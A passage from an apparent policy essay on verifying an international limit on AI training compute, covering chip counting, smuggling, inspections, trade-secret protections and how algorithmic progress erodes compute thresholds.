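American companies publish more about their chips than Chinese companies do, but they have so many that even a small percentage error in counting them would matter. If the United States had about 72% of the world's roughly 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, it had about 14.4 million. If inspectors missed 5% of those, they would leave 720,000 H100e uncounted, slightly more than Epoch AI's median estimate for everything smuggled into China.

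The American government currently leans against this kind of access. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, says dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Nvidia's new location requirement covers companies outside the United States, so it does not assure China about American data centres. A treaty would need Congress and the companies to accept inspections that the government now rejects in principle.

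### Trade secrets and better algorithms

Developers have good reasons to fear inspections. Training records contain a company's data, methods and failed experiments, and an inspector could steal its most valuable asset by copying a model's parameters. Detailed maps of data centres would also help anyone planning to sabotage them.

Shavit's fingerprints are meant to reduce this risk. The developer could keep its records on its own premises, and a machine that both sides had examined could repeat the selected stretches of training and report only whether they matched. This is promising, but AI chips can produce slightly different results when they repeat the same calculation, so the machine has to tolerate small differences without leaving room for cheating. The two governments would also have to trust a machine in a building that one of them controls.

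Neither government is likely to open its military sites to inspectors, whatever protections they offer. An agreement could exclude those sites, but then either side could move a prohibited training run to one. This is less of a problem if the compute limit is very high, because a run that exceeds it would need a large cluster, which is difficult to hide even on a military base.

Better algorithms are a more lasting problem. If the compute needed for a given ability falls at least threefold a year, as the comparison of GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V3 suggested, governments would have to lower the limit at least that fast to keep the ability out of reach.

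| Years after the agreement | Limit needed (FLOP) | H100e needed to reach it in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 293,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 98,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 33,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 |

A training run that once needed more chips than any known Chinese site has could, after three years, fit in an ordinary AI computing centre. The uncounted chips would matter more each year even if no more were smuggled in. Distillation from larger models built before the agreement could weaken the limit further.

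Scher, Abecassis and colleagues respond by proposing to ban research that would make dangerous AI easier to build, including some work on more efficient training. The ban follows from their aim, but it is far harder to check than a limit on chips, because a researcher can develop a better algorithm with a few chips and write it down in a few pages. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and both governments would have to let outsiders question their scientists.
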